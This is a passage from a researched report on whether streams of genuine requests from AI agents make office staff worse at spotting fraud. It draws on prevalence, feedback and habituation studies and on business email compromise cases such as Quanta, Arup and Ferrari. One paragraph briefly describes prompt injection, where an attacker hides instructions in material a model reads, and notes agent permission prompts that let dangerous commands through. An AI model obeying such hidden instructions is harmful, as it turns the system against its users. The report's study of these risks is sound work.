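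Sarno and Neider also varied the number of emails. A heavier load lowered accuracy when half the emails were phishing, but they did not report such a drop when phishing was rare. Their results therefore don't show that a heavy load makes rare attacks even harder to spot, though it might in an office with many agents.

The evidence for a low-prevalence effect is therefore much weaker for email than for pictures. The clerk would plausibly miss a larger share of frauds as they became rarer, but nobody has a good estimate of how much larger.

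### When it is right to miss more

Even a clerk with perfect judgement about costs and probabilities would miss a larger share of frauds when they are rare. Querying a request makes sense when the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. With Bayes' rule, this becomes a rule about evidence. The clerk should query a request when

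likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as likely this evidence is to appear in a harmful request as in a harmless one.

To work out how many frauds the clerk would catch, suppose that the evidence in harmless and harmful requests follows two normal curves of the same width. This is the *equal-variance assumption*. Suppose also that d′ is 2, so the harmless requests centre on 0 and the harmful ones on 2, measured in standard deviations. The likelihood ratio at a point x on the scale is then e^(2x − 2). Setting this equal to the ratio that the rule requires gives the best criterion:

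x = 1 + ln(required ratio) ÷ 2

If one request in five is harmful and the two errors are equally bad, the required ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the best criterion is 1.69, which is 0.31 below the average harmful request. About 62% of a normal curve lies above that point, so the clerk catches about 62% of harmful requests.

If only one request in 100 is harmful, the required ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 and the best criterion rises to 3.30. That is 1.30 above the average harmful request, so the clerk catches only about 10% of harmful requests, even though the clerk can tell them from harmless ones just as well as before.

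A stolen payment costs far more than a phone call, so it is unrealistic to assume that misses and false alarms cost the same. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the required ratio when 1% of requests are harmful drops from 99 to 0.99. The best criterion is then about 1.0, and the clerk catches 84% of harmful requests but also queries 16% of harmless ones.

| Harmful share | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Required ratio | Hits | Harmless requests queried |
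|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.99 | 44% | 1.6% |

Sawyer and Hancock interpret their result as a decline in people's ability to detect and respond to attacks. The results in the table could also be explained by a sensible change of criterion, which would lower the hit rate at 1% too.

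Rarity is the biggest problem for people who are already poor at spotting fraud. *The Geometry of Suspicion*, an eye-tracking study of phishing detection, measured an average sensitivity (d′) of 1.62. At that level, if missing a harmful request is as bad as querying a genuine one, a clerk using the best strategy catches 48% of harmful requests when a fifth of all requests are harmful, but only 2% when a hundredth are. At a d′ of 0.5, which is nearer to what Sarno and Neider found, the clerk should query practically nothing at either rate. All these figures assume equal variance, which may well be wrong for fraud because fraudulent requests range from crude scams to near-perfect copies and so probably vary more than genuine ones.

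The best criterion also depends on who bears the consequences of each error. Suppose one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a fraud costs the firm $20,000 and a query costs $4 of staff time. A miss is then 5,000 times as costly as a false alarm. With a d′ of 2, the firm would want the clerk to query 42% of genuine requests to catch 96% of frauds. But the firm bears the loss from a fraud, while the clerk annoys colleagues with every needless query. If the clerk therefore treated a miss as only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for the clerk would catch only about 10% of frauds.

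Changing the incentives would probably help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards made people quicker and more accurate at detecting rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger effect when reward and prevalence conflicted.

### Removing attacks and adding genuine requests

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which automated filters make attacks rarer, so people become more likely to miss those that remain. But people can still miss fewer attacks in total. Suppose an inbox has 800 genuine emails and 200 attacks, and a filter removes all but 8 of the attacks. At the table's hit rates for equal costs, the clerk would miss about 76 attacks without the filter and about 7 with it.

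Agents lower the share of fraud in a different way, by adding genuine requests while the number of frauds stays the same. Suppose a clerk receives 1,000 requests a year, 10 of them fraudulent, and agents then add 9,000 genuine ones. If missing a fraud is 100 times as bad as making a needless query, the clerk's best policy is now to require stronger evidence before querying a request, which means catching about four of the ten frauds instead of about eight. The clerk makes roughly 158 needless queries a year in both cases, so colleagues would have no reason to think anything had changed.

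Routine delegation has this drawback even if the clerk doesn't become tired, complacent or less skilled. This assumes that querying a request takes as much time and effort as before. If a colleague's agent could confirm a request in seconds, false alarms would waste less of both, and the clerk should query more often. That would only help if the confirmation came from a source the fraudster didn't control.

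### When rare problems make people more suspicious

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment most like judging requests, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. Other people had already rated how ethical the proposals were. One harmless proposal was to have people list the cities they would most like to visit. An ambiguous one was to give people a plant, tell them it was a remedy for itching and record their reaction when it made them itch.

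The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for half the students, while for the other half it fell in steps after the first 96 proposals, to about 4%. By the end, the students who saw fewer unethical proposals rejected ambiguous ones more often than at the start, while the other group's rejection rate did not change.

Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*, because people's idea of what counts as unethical expands as clear examples become less common. They found the same effect when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. With the dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to stay consistent.

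If clerks behaved like these students, they would become more suspicious, not less, as frauds became rare. They would start to query odd but harmless requests, such as an agent's request for a deposit before noon with no reason given. They might also catch some subtle frauds that had previously seemed acceptable.

There is some doubt about how dependable the effect is. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a March 2026 call for replications, includes a report of one failed attempt to repeat the first dot experiment online. But another online experiment found the effect and something that can reverse it.

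### How feedback changes the direction

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reconciled the two findings. Participants judged whether dots were blue, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Blue dots made up half of the first 200 dots and a tenth of the next 400. The analysis covered 51 people. Once blue dots were rare, people given feedback became less likely to call a given dot blue, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, but without feedback they became more likely to, as Levari and colleagues had found. Their ability to tell blue dots from other dots (d′) stayed largely the same in both cases.

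Lyu and colleagues think the difference depends on what people can keep track of. When targets are rare, someone who gets feedback will notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, because most cases are harmless, so they say "yes" less often. Someone who gets no feedback notices only that they keep saying "no". They may suspect that they have become too strict and start saying "yes" to borderline cases.

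Later work on visual search mostly supports this account. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for Ts among Ls when 80% or 20% of the pictures contained a T. With feedback, people missed more Ts when they were rarer. Without feedback, they didn't reliably miss more when Ts were rarer, but they did raise more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards a stricter criterion was larger in experiments with feedback after every answer, and warn that such experiments may exaggerate the effect in workplaces where feedback is scarce.

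To study a task closer to professional judgement than spotting dots and letters, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, used images of white blood cells. Blast cells are abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The participants were 25 novices, who had a short training session, and 21 experts, most of them medical technologists. Blast cells made up half of the images at first and a fifth later.

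With feedback, both groups became stricter about what they called a blast cell when blast cells became rarer, though the experts' criterion shifted less. The shift was significant both for experts who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year and for those who examined fewer than 500, so extensive practice did not prevent it. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. Concept change may therefore be weaker when people have a fairly clear idea of what they are looking for.

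Unlike the novices, experts who started without feedback were already somewhat reluctant to call cells abnormal. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that the experts brought this caution from work in which blast cells are less common. They also cite studies in which people who knew that targets were rare showed the low-prevalence effect without any feedback. A clerk who knows that nearly all requests are genuine could likewise become reluctant to call one suspicious, without ever having made a mistake.

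*You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, comes closer to fraud. It varied feedback and how often the photograph did not match the person. When mismatches were rare, people wrongly accepted a larger share of them, and did so with comparatively high confidence. If clerks behave similarly, those who approve a rare fraud may not feel enough doubt to check it again.

### What people find out after they decide

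In the experiments, people either heard about every mistake or about none. A clerk hears about some kinds of mistake much sooner than others.

| The clerk's decision | If the request is genuine | If the request is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approves it | Nothing happens | Nothing happens until someone misses the money |
| Queries it | The colleague confirms it, perhaps with some irritation | The colleague denies having sent it |

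A clerk gets quick feedback on queries but almost none on approvals. Since fraud is rare, nearly all of that feedback will be that the query was unnecessary, even if the clerk's criterion is exactly right. In the example where 1% of requests are harmful and the clerk catches 84% of them, about 95% of the clerk's queries are false alarms. The clerk might query more after learning of misses, but these go unnoticed for weeks.

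If Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right, the clerk's criterion should become stricter, as it did for people who got feedback in their experiments. The clerk might become even stricter than those people, who, unlike the clerk, learned about each miss. This is a prediction, since none of these studies gave people feedback on false alarms alone. Researchers could test it fairly simply by telling some participants only about their needless queries and others about every mistake.

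Late feedback may not correct the clerk's criterion. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect when people received a summary after a block of answers instead of feedback on each one, though all six comparisons came from a single publication. A monthly fraud report might work no better. Feedback is also unlikely to make the clerk better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, which tested 518 people, found that feedback reduced their bias but did not change their sensitivity. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at fixing hidden defects after they saw their results, but the study did not compare them with people who received no feedback.

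Permission prompts give programmers a different mixture of feedback. When they approve a command, the agent carries on and the work usually succeeds, so approving seems to have been right. They may find out within minutes that a command deleted the wrong files, but they may never learn that one sent a password to an attacker. When they refuse a command, the work stops or the agent tries something else, and they seldom learn whether the command would have done any harm. Their criterion for refusing will probably become stricter too, but more because refusals delay their work than because they count their errors.

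Concept change is more likely among people who judge many requests and rarely learn the outcomes. A compliance officer who flags agents' messages for another department to investigate could be in this position. If the officer begins to flag few messages, they may worry that they are missing something and start flagging messages they would have thought harmless a year earlier. That would give the investigators more work, but it wouldn't make the officer easier to deceive. A worker on RentAHuman gets equally little feedback but isn't responsible for looking for abuse, so they have less reason to worry about finding none.

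People may also keep a strict criterion after the conditions that produced it have changed. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that prevalence and feedback in one set of images affected people's decisions about the next set. In the blood-cell experiment, some novices completed a run with feedback in which blast cells were rare, then a run without feedback in which half the cells were blast cells. At their level of sensitivity, the criterion they carried over would let them identify about 30% of the blast cells in the second run, compared with about 60% for novices who started with that kind of run. The novices who carried over the strict criterion had not relaxed it by the end of the 120 images.

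This could matter if fraudsters attack in waves. A clerk who has learned from a quiet year that questioning requests is a waste of time might keep approving them when a campaign begins, because nobody would yet have discovered the frauds that got through. But the novices' experiment lasted only about an hour, and nobody told them that blast cells had become common again. A clerk who heard that a neighbouring firm had lost money to a fake agent would at least have a reason to start asking questions.

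## Does getting used to harmless requests carry over to harmful ones?

After forty genuine requests, the clerk may react less to the next one. The third link of the argument depends on whether the clerk also reacts less to anything that resembles those requests. If so, a fraudster only has to imitate an agent, but a fraudster gains little if the effect is limited to familiar messages from familiar agents.

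Even plants habituate in this way. *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes how *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when touched, but after enough touches reopens them and stops responding. Closing the leaflets interferes with photosynthesis, so it is worth doing only if the touch is a real threat. Querying a request interrupts other work, so the clerk also has good reason to stop querying the kinds of requests that have always been harmless.

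Habituation can generalise to similar things, but unlike tiredness, it doesn't weaken responses to everything. A habituated clerk responds less to familiar requests and ones like them, but would react as strongly as ever to something quite different.

### A security warning among Batman pictures

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, studied 600 online workers to test whether getting used to notifications carries over to security warnings. Participants classified pictures of Batman on web pages as photographs or cartoons, with ten seconds for each. A small notification then reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. A browser security warning replaced the notification after the first picture for half the participants and after the fifteenth for the rest, who had already dismissed 14 notifications.

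The warnings were fake, but the instructions described the pages as live websites with the usual risks. Participants rated the warnings as fairly realistic, and one wrote afterwards that they "got bamboozled".

Each participant saw only one kind of warning. A request to share the user's location looked most like the score notification, and a request to install a browser extension looked fairly similar. Messages about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs that can carry malware) looked quite different.

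| Warning | Clicked through when shown first | Clicked through after 14 notifications | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20–5.62) |
| Install extension | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89–4.24) |
| Save program | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14–7.34) |
| Open macros | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18–1.92) |

The percentages come from the odds in the paper. When the location warning came first, 33 people clicked through it for every 100 who did not. Those are odds of 0.33, or a probability of about 25% (0.33 ÷ 1.33). After 14 notifications, the odds were 2.60 times as high (the odds ratio), which gives odds of 0.86 and a probability of about 46%.

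This is a large change after two or three minutes of harmless notifications. The rise for the extension warning is less certain because its p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect only a change in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The experiment also can't show whether participants lost sensitivity or changed their criterion, because they had to click "continue" on every harmless notification, so they could not raise a false alarm.

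### Why the researchers showed people a duck

To check whether the notifications had tired people out, Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. Tiredness should have made those who saw the duck late react differently from those who saw it first, but both groups took about the same time to respond. By contrast, the average response time to the location warning fell from about 4.2 seconds to 3.1.

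The duck picture is an imperfect control because it tested only people's speed, and not whether they would make a dangerous decision. A picture that strange might also have made tired participants more alert. But participants are very unlikely to have been tired after a few minutes of Batman pictures. More plausibly, they had become absorbed in the task or had learned where to click. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out either explanation.

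They conclude that people carried over more of their habituation to warnings that looked like the notifications. The clicks give this some support, since a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between the two similar warnings and the two dissimilar ones. But only about 2 in 60 people agreed to save the program in either position, so the study could easily have missed a rise. The warnings also differed in subject, and a website that tries to download a program while someone is sorting pictures is suspicious however the message looks.

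The other measures fit the conclusion less well. Vance and colleagues treat faster cursor movement over a warning as a sign of less attention. After 14 notifications, cursor speed rose by about 0.1 pixels per millisecond on each of the two similar warnings, but by about 0.2 on the macro warning and 0.3 on the program warning. If similarity were the cause, speed should have risen more on the similar warnings. People also responded to the program warning about half a second faster. Vance and colleagues count this as no change, although they report a p-value of 0.021.

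The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that harmless notifications can make people less careful with a warning they have never seen, and weaker evidence that the effect depends on appearance.

### The 2025 experiments

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a journal paper with the same main title, reports three more experiments. Two were in the field, and the third used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Together they showed that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, but less so when the warning looks different or requires a different kind of response. The field experiments partly address the objection that sorting Batman pictures for money is nothing like ordinary computer use.

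A recognised sign of habituation in brain imaging is that parts of the brain respond less to an image each time it is repeated (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020, *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*). If the brain also responds less to a new warning after many notifications, the habituation has probably spread from the notifications to the warning.

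Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues described an earlier plan for such an experiment in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*. They suggest that the type of response might matter because people form a *schema*, a remembered routine for dealing with a familiar situation. The routine for pop-ups is to click and move on. Someone who has to drag a slider to dismiss a warning can't follow that routine, and so may stop to think. The researchers planned to show people in an fMRI scanner many notifications and occasional warnings. Some warnings would have the standard design, and others would look different or have a slider.

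The 2025 paper also argues that generalisation happens without people's awareness, so it may affect even someone who can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If so, a clerk who passes a quiz on telling an agent's requests from fraudulent ones could still approve a fraudulent one at work.

If getting used to harmless requests carries over to harmful ones that look the same, permission prompts are the biggest worry. A coding agent typically asks to run a dangerous command in the same box, with the same buttons, as a harmless one. In Anthropic's test, only the text of the prompt changed, and most testers approved the dangerous command. A fraudster could exploit the same weakness in the clerk by copying the layout of an agent's emails, but not by telephoning, at least if appearance is what matters.

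### Consent dialogs that look like licence agreements

A much larger field experiment also suggests that a request's appearance affects whether people accept it. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent request. Users consented more readily the more the request resembled an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text people must accept before using a program. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made them less likely to consent.

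Böhme and Köpsell think that years of licence agreements had trained people to click "accept". They inferred this, because their experiment varied how the dialog looked but not how many licence agreements people had seen before. Consenting was also not necessarily a mistake. The researchers suspected that the habit "seems to spill over" to decisions about safety and privacy (quoted by Vance and colleagues), but they did not test this.

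People might also accept anything that looks like a licence agreement because they have learned that such dialogs offer no real choice. This is different from responding less to a dialog after seeing it many times. Sauro, in *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, examined records from about 2,500 software users and found that they spent a median of six seconds on the agreement. Sauro points out that anyone who declines can't use the software, so there is little reason to read it. A clerk does have a choice about a payment request, so the comparison is closest in offices where questioning a request never changes what happens.

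### How long it lasts and where it applies

Habituation persists overnight, unlike the vigilance decrement. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and brain activity over five working days. Attention to security warnings dropped sharply during the week and recovered only partly between days.

Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, also ran a three-week field study of people downloading apps. The Fox School of Business reports that by the end, 55% of people whose warnings always looked the same still heeded them, compared with nearly 80% of those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Both studies show that habituation can last for weeks. Because they repeated the security warnings themselves, they don't show that habituation to harmless messages carries over to harmful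 ones in that time.

Habituation can also be tied to the place where it developed. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) gives the example of someone who sleeps through the ticking of a bedside clock, then takes the clock to the sofa and lies awake listening to it. In the psychologist Allan Wagner's theory, people come to associate a repeated stimulus with its surroundings. They then respond to it less in those surroundings because they expect it. In new surroundings they don't expect it, so the response returns.

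According to Wagner's theory, habituation fades quickly when repetitions are close together and lasts longer when they are spaced out, because spacing gives the association with the surroundings time to form. Forty requests spread over a day might therefore habituate the clerk for longer than forty in a row, even though they are much less tiring.

Dissegna and colleagues found little evidence from humans, and the results conflict. In one experiment, people learned to ignore a distracting flash while they worked on a task in front of a picture of the countryside. The next day, those who saw the same picture still ignored the flash, but it distracted those who saw an industrial landscape. Two other studies measured how much people's skin reacted to repeated shapes, tones or vibrations, and found that changing the surroundings made no difference.

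If a clerk's habituation is tied to the inbox where agents' requests arrive, the clerk should still give a fraudulent phone call full attention, but would be least responsive to a fraudulent email in that inbox.

### When people's idea of normal changes

A clerk could also read the forty-first request carefully and approve it because nothing about it seems wrong any more. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar change at NASA and called it the *normalisation of deviance*.

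The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, after an O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had known for years that hot gas could damage these seals. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers investigated the damage and used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

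In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) argues that NASA judged the damage after each flight against what it had already accepted, so the limit of acceptable damage rose gradually without anyone having to decide to ignore a danger. She rejects the explanation that managers knowingly overrode the engineers to keep to a schedule.

In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, Schneier applies the idea to computer security. He quotes a definition in which people inside an organisation get so used to breaking a rule that they stop noticing, while outsiders still see the breach. Researchers could measure this change by showing the same requests to a firm's staff and to similar staff elsewhere, then checking whether the firm's own staff found fewer of them strange.

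Writers on AI have so far used the idea mainly as an argument. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on the blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger uses "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. Researchers keep demonstrating *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and Rehberger takes this as a sign that designers trust models too much. Willison (2025), discussing the essay, asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes a headline-grabbing economic loss.

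Both write about people who build or adopt AI systems, not people who answer requests. The demonstrations show that the systems have weaknesses, but not that anyone's standards have slipped. To show that, a researcher would have to find the same designer or firm accepting a risk it used to refuse. The closest evidence is the growing number of Claude Code users who let the agent run some commands without asking, though some of them may have chosen sensibly.

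The comparison with *Challenger* is also loose. The damaged seals that NASA learned to accept were an early form of the failure that destroyed the shuttle. When a colleague's agent asks for a deposit before noon without giving a reason, the request may carry no risk at all, and it comes from a different source than a fraudulent one would, so it is not an early form of fraud. A closer parallel would be a firm that lets staff skip the usual phone call when an agent asks for a payment, because the call has never turned up a problem. Each skipped call breaks a safety rule and leaves a gap that a fraudster can use.

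Some evidence that people relax when nothing goes wrong comes from a very different setting. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) studied North Korean defectors in China, who face surveillance that is mostly invisible to them. Some became less afraid as they learned more about the threats, and they protected themselves more precisely. Others relaxed because a long time had passed without visible harm, without understanding the threats any better. The paper calls this "erosive habituation". Some defectors who had learned from past persecution how they might be caught seemed to stay vigilant.

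Like the defectors, a clerk may see no consequences until long after a mistake. But people's standards can also tighten. In Levari and colleagues' ethics experiment, students became stricter about ambiguous proposals as clearly unethical ones became rare.

### The experiment nobody has run

Getting used to how requests look should have a different effect from coming to see the requests themselves as normal. If a caller claiming to be a director demands a payment before noon and gives no reason, a clerk who is only used to the look of agents' emails should still be suspicious, but one who has come to see such demands as normal should be less so. Existing studies don't show which explanation is right because they have tested messages that look alike, but not messages with similar meanings. They also haven't tested whether any effect carries over from software to human impostors, or whether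 it grows over months.

An experiment could randomly assign office staff who handle payments to one of four groups for six months:

- One group does its usual work.
- One also receives forty genuine requests a day from colleagues' agents, all of them ordinary.
- One receives the same number from agents, but some are odd: they set a tight deadline, give no reason or repeat an earlier request.
- One receives those same odd and ordinary requests directly from colleagues.

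Comparing the two groups that get agents' requests would show what difference the oddities make. Comparing the two groups that get odd requests would show whether it matters that an agent sent them. The researchers would then plant false requests of three kinds, with these predictions for staff who had received odd requests from agents:

| False request | If staff are tired | If they are used to the look | If their idea of normal has changed |
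|---|---|---|---|
| An email in the agents' usual layout, with a good reason for changing a supplier's bank details | Stop fewer | Stop fewer | No change |
| A call from a supposed director who wants a payment before noon and gives no reason | Stop fewer | No change | Stop fewer |
| A call from a supposed supplier with a good reason for changing its bank details | Stop fewer | No change | No change |

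Staff could stop fewer requests of all three kinds because fraud is rare, just as they would if they were tired. Planting some of the requests on Monday mornings and others on Friday afternoons would help to separate the two effects, since rest would relieve only the tiredness. The researchers would also have to count false alarms.

Some methods for testing this already exist. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly, then tested whether they noticed when the text in one field changed. A similar test could show staff the same payment request repeatedly, then change the account number. Anderson, Vance and Eargle proposed using eye tracking to see whether people look less at emails they have effectively seen before. Eye tracking would show here whether staff had read the account number.

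Staff also must not know that the study is about fraud. *Eye tracking study to analyze context encoding during phishing decision making* gave 48 students fictional identities and 50 emails to sort, without telling them to look for phishing. Fatigue had no significant effect on how easily they were fooled, although their response bias shifted slightly in later trials. A single session can't show how six months of requests would affect staff.

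The main obstacle to testing this is the number of people needed. Suppose staff who received no agent requests stopped 50% of false requests, and staff who did receive them stopped 40%. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the drop affects emails but not phone calls would take about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in all, if each person faced only one false request. Giving each person several false requests would reduce the number of people needed, but staff might start to expect them, and fraud would no longer be rare.

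A large company could run a cheaper version while it introduces agents. It could choose at random which departments get them first, then send the same fake requests to departments with and without agents and compare the results. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails, so they would mainly have to add phone calls and record how often people query genuine requests.

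## What do business email compromise cases show about unusual requests that got through?

Nobody has run that experiment. Much of what is known about how real staff respond to false requests comes from cases of business email compromise (BEC), a fraud in which someone poses as a trusted person or supplier. These cases are mainly evidence about the last step of the argument, that attackers profit from reduced scrutiny. Most happened before AI agents were common, so they also show how well such fraud works without agents.

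### How the fraud works

A fraudster who wants to redirect a company's payments first has to learn who pays whom, how much and when. Some of this is public, and a hacked mailbox can supply the rest. The fraudster then needs a believable identity, such as an email address one letter away from the real one, or a real account they have broken into. Next they ask for a payment, or for money already owed to go to a different account. If the recipient agrees, the fraudster moves the money through other accounts before anyone notices.

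Business email compromise doesn't always involve email. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), also counts schemes that use phone numbers and virtual meetings.

Business email compromise is useful for studying whether people notice unusual requests because the message often contains nothing that security software could recognise as dangerous. It may have no attachment or link, and if it comes from a hijacked account, even the address is right. A person then has to judge the request itself, because nothing else about the message is wrong.

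In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri who was completing a property purchase received an email that seemed to come from the title company, the firm handling the sale. It gave instructions for wiring more than $1.3 million. Home buyers expect such an email and seldom have an earlier payment to compare the account number with.

### The FBI's figures

BEC was the second most expensive crime reported to IC3 in 2025, after investment fraud. Losses averaged about $123,000 per complaint.

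| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, across all types of crime, with losses of $893 million. Only 135 of them were about BEC, with losses of just over $30 million, or about 1% of all BEC losses.

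SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum. That is probably right, because someone who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether an AI wrote it. But the AI label depends on what victims write, so it also includes cases where they only suspected AI. The FBI did not track the category in 2024, according to PPC Land, so there is no trend to examine yet. The label also covers only the fraudster's tools, not whether the victim was used to requests from AI agents.

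All these figures leave out victims who never complain, and CyberScoop notes that nobody knows how many there are. Roberts (2017), in *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam*, reports that many executives keep quiet because they fear the stigma and don't want to encourage other criminals.

People who recognise a false request and delete it have even less reason to file a complaint, so the FBI's figures can't show what share of attempts succeed, the number that matters most for the worry about agents.

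Surveys don't fill the gap. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams*, describes a survey of 750 American finance staff by Yooz, which sells invoice-processing software. It found that 70% either said fraudsters had tried to steal a payment from their organisation in the previous two years or couldn't rule it out. Combining those answers makes the figure almost meaningless, because staff at a firm that had never been targeted could still be unsure.

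### Google and Facebook pay the wrong Quanta

Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, got two American technology companies to send more than $120 million to bank accounts he controlled. This account comes from *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, which draws on court records and the indictment to which he pleaded guilty. It does not name the companies, but Roberts identified them as Google and Facebook, and both companies confirmed this.

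Google and Facebook bought large numbers of servers from Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Staff at Google and Facebook then received emails that seemed to come from Quanta employees, telling them to pay what they owed Quanta into those accounts.

Roberts, writing before the guilty plea, described forged invoices that tricked the companies into paying for computer supplies. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the companies did owe the money, and the forged invoices and contracts went to banks to support the large transfers. Staff who checked whether the servers had arrived, or whether the amount was right, would therefore have found nothing wrong. The request was unusual because it directed payments for a Taiwanese manufacturer to Latvia and Cyprus.

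The payments went on for about two years. Google said it had detected the fraud and recouped the money. Facebook went to prosecutors for help and said it had recovered most of its money. Neither company explained who had noticed the fraud or what had revealed it.

The requests seem to have got through because they looked routine. Both companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with the supplier, and the official account mentions no demand for secrecy or order from a senior manager. Of the three cases, this one is therefore the most similar to that of the clerk who approved a change to a supplier's bank details.

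But the case doesn't show that routine had made the staff less careful, because they may never have questioned new bank details. To show a decline, investigators would have to find that the same staff used to question them and had gradually stopped.

### Arup's employee notices, then pays

In January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the engineering firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The message mentioned a secret transaction, according to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*. HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) reports that the employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

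Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a realistic AI imitation that the fraudsters had made from public video and audio. The employee put the doubts aside and sent HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million (Fortune, 2024), in 15 transfers. Business Insider India reports that the employee discovered the fraud about a week later by contacting headquarters.

The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator that doesn't name Arup, describes how the call worked. Police believe the fraudsters had recorded it in advance, so the people on screen could not respond to the employee. An unexpected question might therefore have exposed the fraud. After giving the instruction, the fraudster ended the meeting under a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

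The request was secret and odd enough to make the employee suspicious, so the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) is misleading when it calls the payment "seemingly routine". Authority and the presence of familiar faces persuaded the employee to pay anyway. A police officer quoted by Tech Monitor said the employee made the transfers because the people on the call looked real.

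The employee therefore noticed at first that the request was unusual, but then mistakenly accepted a confirmation that the fraudsters had arranged. The result would have been the same if years of odd requests from agents had dulled the employee's suspicion, so the case is poor evidence that firms lose money because their staff stop noticing unusual requests.

### Ferrari's executive asks about a book

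A fraudster tried something similar on Ferrari in July 2024. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that an executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked for "utmost discretion". Both the phone number and the profile picture were unfamiliar.

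The executive then got a phone call from someone who convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential, and that the deal required a currency hedge to protect against changes in exchange rates. The executive grew suspicious and began to notice slight mechanical intonations. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

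Here the fraudster relied on authority and secrecy, and the executive noticed the problem in time. The secrecy was a warning sign, but it also gave the caller an excuse for the unfamiliar number. In the Arup case, too, a demand for secrecy could have discouraged the employee from asking a colleague for advice.

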